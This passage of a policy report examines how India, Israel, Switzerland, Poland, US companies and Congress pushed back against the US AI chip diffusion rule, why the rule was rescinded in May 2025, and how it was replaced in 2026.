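India planned to raise the rule with Washington through iCET, a US-Indian forum on critical and emerging technology, an unnamed official told the *Economic Times*. The official said the rule was "not an immediate crisis" but was important to raise. The electronics and IT ministry shared its analysis and concerns with the office of Ajit Doval, the national security adviser, who led the Indian side of iCET, according to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?*.

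The government's purchases support that assessment. Outlook Business reported that it was buying about 10,000 AI chips under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth $1.25 billion. If they were all as powerful as the H100, they would have used about a fifth of the cap.

Private plans were much larger. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, intended to build a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia in Jamnagar, Gujarat. A gigawatt could power very roughly 700,000 H100s, allowing for servers and cooling. That is about 14 times the country cap and more than twice what the rule would have let a single approved operator import by 2027. Reliance might not have filled the site by then, but it could not have done so unless the rule's limits changed.

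On 13 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Trump announced a technology partnership called TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. They promised a joint "roadmap" whose goals included speeding up the construction of American-made AI infrastructure in India. This gave Indian officials a good argument against the diffusion rule, because a rule inherited from Biden now hindered something Trump himself had promised.

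The argument came up on 10 April at a meeting of companies, lawyers, outside experts and officials from both countries. The think tank Carnegie India hosted it during a summit that it ran jointly with India's foreign ministry. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that the participants generally agreed that the rule's purpose was sound but that Washington should revise it in light of TRUST. American officials heard the case, but the meeting was not an official negotiation, so it does not prove that India formally requested the change.

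An executive from a US chip company told the meeting that India would soon exceed its cap, because the cap would cover only about 17,000 next-generation chips and Indian demand for them was growing. The executive added that the 7% limit on cloud companies could affect the investment plans of those that already had a large presence in India. The chip company had an obvious interest in looser limits, and the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, disagreed about demand. In *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, it judged that the country could have bought all the chips it wanted "in the next few years". It was more concerned that talent and investment would move to Tier 1 countries, and that multinational companies' offices in India might have to seek permission for chips or go without.

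The disagreement is mostly about how many of the announced data centres would go ahead. The cap easily covered what India was buying in early 2025, but it would be far too small if even one project like Jamnagar approached its planned size.

The April meeting recommended that Washington set caps according to a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. The case for considering population is strong, because identical caps allowed India one H100-equivalent for roughly every 29,000 people and Estonia one for about every 27 people. But there is no obvious reason for a cap meant to limit smuggling or the size of foreign training centres to rise in proportion to population.

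### How the three approaches compare

Israel offered stricter controls on exports and Chinese investment, the closest match to what BIS had said it wanted. These controls would have reduced the risk of diversion and might also have supported a request to double the cap. But by May, Israel could not get enough of Washington's attention to conclude a deal.

The appeal to Switzerland's long reliability came mainly from CH++. Parmelin himself argued that the United States would lose useful research. That was probably a better argument to put to the Americans, since BIS had chosen countries partly for how their firms would use AI. Poland had already tried an appeal to loyalty, and it could cite a military alliance, which neutral Switzerland could not. The weakness of the Swiss campaign was that it offered Washington little it did not already have.

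India had more to offer American companies because it was a large market where they already planned to build. It could also present a change in the rule as a way to carry out Trump's agreement with Modi, without asking Trump to admit that India had been treated unfairly. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that any replacement for the rule keep the tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland more favourably, as major US partners.

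## What did Washington do with the objections, and who else wanted the rule gone?

The objections reached the top of the Commerce Department while Biden was still president, but BIS did not change the list. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, telephoned Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, to express deep concern about limiting a large group of EU members' access to advanced processors. This account comes from a Polish minister's written reply to the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, which says Virkkunen told him about the call when they met on 16 January 2025. The minister referred to the regulations as "proposed", so Virkkunen may have called before BIS announced them.

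The Trump administration inherited the rule on 20 January and took almost four months to decide what to do with it. In February it was still refusing to make exceptions, even for Israel.

### The public comments

BIS's Federal Register entry shows 67 comments on the rule by 17 May but does not include the commenters' names. Anthropic, IAPS and DIGITALEUROPE, none of which is a government, filed comments. Even if all 67 had come from different Tier 2 governments, about 50 of the roughly 120 countries in the group would have filed nothing on the public docket.

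This is weak evidence of how strongly governments felt, because they had more direct ways to complain. Poland used its ministers and embassy, and Switzerland hired lobbyists. The comments probably had little to do with the decision. BIS said on 7 May that it would replace the rule, eight days before the comment period closed. DIGITALEUROPE filed its comment on 12 May, and BIS released its announcement the next day, with a PDF version dated 12 May. BIS did not refer to any comments in that announcement.

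### From tiers to bilateral deals

On 29 April, Reuters reported that officials were considering replacing the tiers with a worldwide licence requirement and negotiating access to chips with each government. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, told Reuters that some people were pushing for this. Officials were also considering lowering the limit on licence-free orders from about 1,700 H100-equivalents to 500.

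This plan would have addressed only part of the allies' complaint. Poland would no longer have been in a lower tier than Germany, but it would have had to negotiate for chips it could previously order without asking permission. A Polish university that wanted 1,000 chips would have been worse off than under Biden's rule.

### What BIS said on 7 and 13 May

An unnamed BIS spokesperson confirmed on 7 May that the agency would replace the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* quoted the spokesperson calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". The spokesperson did not mention relations with other countries.

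Six days later BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) repeated that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and added that it would have harmed diplomatic relations with "dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

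The new reason closely matched the complaints of the Polish and Estonian governments, which had objected to their rank more than to any shortage of chips. BIS likewise wrote of "status". The word "downgrading" also fits Poland better than Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, because chip exports to the two Gulf states had needed a licence since October 2023, while exports to Poland had needed none before Biden's rule.

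Still, this is a single sentence in a press release. BIS did not name an offended country or describe a conversation with one, and the administration risked nothing by blaming its predecessor for upsetting allies. In his own statement, Kessler spoke of sharing technology with "trusted foreign countries" and of policies that Biden had tried to impose "on the American people". The first phrase suggests that the administration still meant to distinguish trusted countries from others.

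BIS did not explain why it added the diplomatic reason. The addition may mean very little, since a formal announcement has more room than a spokesperson's comment. Or officials may have wanted something friendly to say to foreign governments in a week when Trump was visiting the Gulf and his negotiators were discussing tariffs with much of the world.

A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) summarised the department's purposes as protecting industry from the rule and keeping the American lead in AI. It described the announcement as mainly about "regulatory relief for industry". GAO was answering a legal question and did not need to list every reason, but its reading fits the order in which BIS gave its reasons.

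### The companies

American technology companies had opposed the rule before most governments knew about it. On 5 January, Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. This was a great exaggeration, since most demand came from the United States and the 18 exempt countries. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it, and in the same statement praised the first Trump administration's approach.

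The companies also took up the allies' complaint. On 27 February Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published an appeal to the new administration that listed American friends the rule had put in Tier 2, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In a March report on Poland, Reuters noted that technology groups including Microsoft were arguing that the restrictions should not extend to a group of US allies. In April, Glueck told Reuters that the tiers made no sense because Israel and Yemen were in the same one. Microsoft and Google are also members of DIGITALEUROPE, which complained to BIS about the unequal treatment of NATO allies.

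Microsoft had a direct interest in how the rule treated countries like Poland, because the rule limited how much computing power US cloud companies could place outside Tier 1. Ten days before his appeal, Smith had announced in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk an investment of about $700 million in Polish cloud and AI infrastructure.

This overlap makes it hard to separate the influence of companies from that of governments. Either the Polish embassy or Microsoft might have told an official that the rule insulted Poland. But the companies' use of the argument suggests they expected it to persuade the Trump administration.

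Poland and Switzerland asked to move to Tier 1, which BIS could have granted by adding two names to a list. The chip and cloud companies, however, wanted to sell to all of Tier 2, including the Gulf and Southeast Asia. BIS dropped the limits for everyone, which was closer to what the companies had asked for.

Critics also objected to the rule's effect on countries that were not US allies. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, by the Washington law firm Steptoe, reports that most critics thought the limits took the wrong approach to geopolitical "swing states" and pushed them towards alternative partners. This argument is more persuasive for the Gulf states, which had the money and plans to exceed their caps, than for Poland, which was far below its cap.

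*Nvidia's flattery of Trump wins reversal of AI chip limits*, a news story reposted by techyes, credits the company with the reversal in its headline. It shows Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the royal court in Riyadh on 13 May, waiting to greet the Saudi crown prince. Huang clearly had access to Trump's circle, but the administration did not always do what he wanted. In April it had restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia's lobbying seems to have been more successful on sales to non-Chinese customers.

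BIS also helped Nvidia on 13 May by issuing guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. Tier 2 buyers now had fewer obstacles to ordering from Nvidia and a new reason to avoid Huawei, its main Chinese rival.

### Republicans in Congress

In April a group of Republican senators wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, asking him to withdraw the rule. Like the companies, they warned that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also criticised the rule at a hearing on 8 May where Brad Smith testified, but BIS had already announced on 7 May that it planned to replace the rule.

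The letter gave the administration political cover by showing that withdrawing a national security rule would have support within the president's own party. It seems less likely to have been an independent cause of the withdrawal, because the senators were repeating arguments that companies had been making since January, and foreign governments, including Switzerland's, were also lobbying Congress.

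### Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Trump landed in Riyadh on the day BIS announced the withdrawal. That same day, Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as the first batch for a project that might use several hundred thousand over five years. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Reuters reported that the two countries had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

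Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE could have carried out these plans under the country caps in Biden's rule without several specially approved operators or a change in the limits. The chip executive at Carnegie India's April meeting estimated that a cap would cover about 17,000 next-generation chips, so Humain's first order alone might have used up the Saudi allowance through 2027. The Emirati plan was many times larger.

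The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies had to comply from 15 May, and an administration that wanted to stop the rule had to act by then wherever Trump was travelling. The withdrawal returned the Gulf states to the October 2023 licence requirement, and the Commerce Department approved large sales to Humain and to G42, an Emirati AI company, only in November 2025. The withdrawal eased legal restrictions more for Poland, which in practice needed no licence once BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

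Gulf demand is still a good explanation for why the administration would not keep the caps and simply move a few allies to Tier 1. Promoting Poland, Israel and Switzerland would have pleased their governments but left the largest prospective buyers in Tier 2 with the same limits.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Biden's rule already gave the United States some leverage over Tier 2 governments. But 18 countries had free access and so had nothing to bargain for, and BIS had published the limits for everyone else. If access depended on separate agreements, the administration could ask each government for something different. After the withdrawal, the US law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new restrictions might give Washington leverage in trade and other negotiations.

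Some of the evidence from individual countries fits this explanation. Israeli officials had found that the US trade representative was handling chip restrictions and tariffs together. PISM's *U.S. Presents "AI Action Plan"* (2025) described the administration's plan, published in July 2025, as stricter than Biden's rule because partners would have to negotiate individual agreements and accept an entire package of American AI technology. The August trade deal with the EU included a large purchase of American chips.

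The wish for leverage explains the plan that Reuters described in April better than it explains the decision in May, when the administration gave up much of its leverage. It could have kept the licence requirement and offered exemptions in return for concessions, but it stopped enforcing the requirement for Poland, Switzerland and India before settling terms with any of them. It kept only the threat of a replacement rule, which kept Switzerland's lobbyists working in June.

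### Who took the credit in Poland?

The US withdrew the rule five days before the first round of Poland's presidential election, and both the Polish government and the opposition claimed credit. Karol Nawrocki, the candidate backed by the conservative opposition party Law and Justice, had met Trump in the Oval Office at the start of May. After the announcement, he wrote on X that he had urged senior White House officials and congressional leaders to reverse the rule. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski credited the government, saying its representatives had been "actively advocating for this change in recent months".

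The main English-language account of Nawrocki's claim is an opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) by Filip Styczynski, of the Center for Intermarium Studies in Washington. It appeared two days before the vote and openly supported Nawrocki. Styczynski wrote that Gawkowski's claim was false and cited a report by TV Republika, a conservative Polish channel critical of the government. The channel had quoted James Hewitt, a spokesman for the National Security Council: "Nawrocki conveyed the urgent need to repeal these regulations."

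Even if the channel quoted Hewitt accurately, he said only that Nawrocki had raised the subject, not that Trump had acted because of it. The White House also preferred Nawrocki, which gave it an obvious reason to be generous to him in the week of the election.

Styczynski also argued that White House sources had seen no evidence of lobbying by Tusk's government. This conflicts with the public record, because Polish officials had been raising the matter with American officials since January. According to PAP, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski also said he had discussed it with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and was glad that Rubio had "taken our arguments into account". Styczynski was also wrong to write that Biden had "removed" Poland from the list of close allies, because Poland had never been on it.

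Marek Wałkuski, Polish Radio's Washington correspondent, rejected Nawrocki's claim. He said in the broadcaster's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) that the decision had "nothing to do with Nawrocki's meeting with Trump" and that Reuters had reported in April that Trump saw chip policy as leverage in trade talks. The dates support him, since officials were already considering ending the tiers for every country before Nawrocki reached Washington.

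He attributes the change to American trade strategy rather than to persuasion by anyone in Warsaw, which also weakens the government's claim. The government could at least point to four months of contacts, but neither side cited an American official who said that Poland had changed the decision.

Sikorski called the dispute "a storm in a teacup" and said Poland's two-year quota had been five times what the country needed. "But we were annoyed there were some categories and groups," he added. The Polish embassy in Washington thanked the Trump administration and called Poland "a trusted ally", the description the Polish government had wanted from the Americans in January.

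### What happened to the rule afterwards

The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. GAO noticed that the web version of the May 2025 announcement described the rescission as "announced", while the PDF described it as only "initiated". The Commerce Department told GAO that the PDF's wording was accurate and that the rule remained in the federal code until BIS completed the rescission.

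On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was also a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that BIS had suspended licensing and reporting duties for every affected company, and that no further step on that policy was pending. The decision did not bring the diffusion rule back into use.

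On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule to repeal parts of the diffusion rule and create what an earlier official summary called a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. BIS withdrew the draft two weeks later without a public explanation, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

In June 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models, and Virkkunen again asked Washington not to discriminate between partners. The United States has since lifted those restrictions.

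BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a new interim final rule. In the notice, it described the old rule as never enforced, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). It kept a few technical provisions, including its worldwide authority over certain foreign-made chips. In its press release, BIS (2026) did not mention the diffusion rule or the allies' complaints. It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule.

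The new rule mainly concerns renting computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US controls had previously let data centres in third countries give Chinese companies remote access to chips that those companies could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents, to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The requirement depends on who the customer is, so it applies equally to data centres in Warsaw and Berlin.

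BIS still sorted countries to some extent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS restored earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers whose parent company is American. All five had been in Tier 2. This time BIS explained its choice, citing the risk of diversion.
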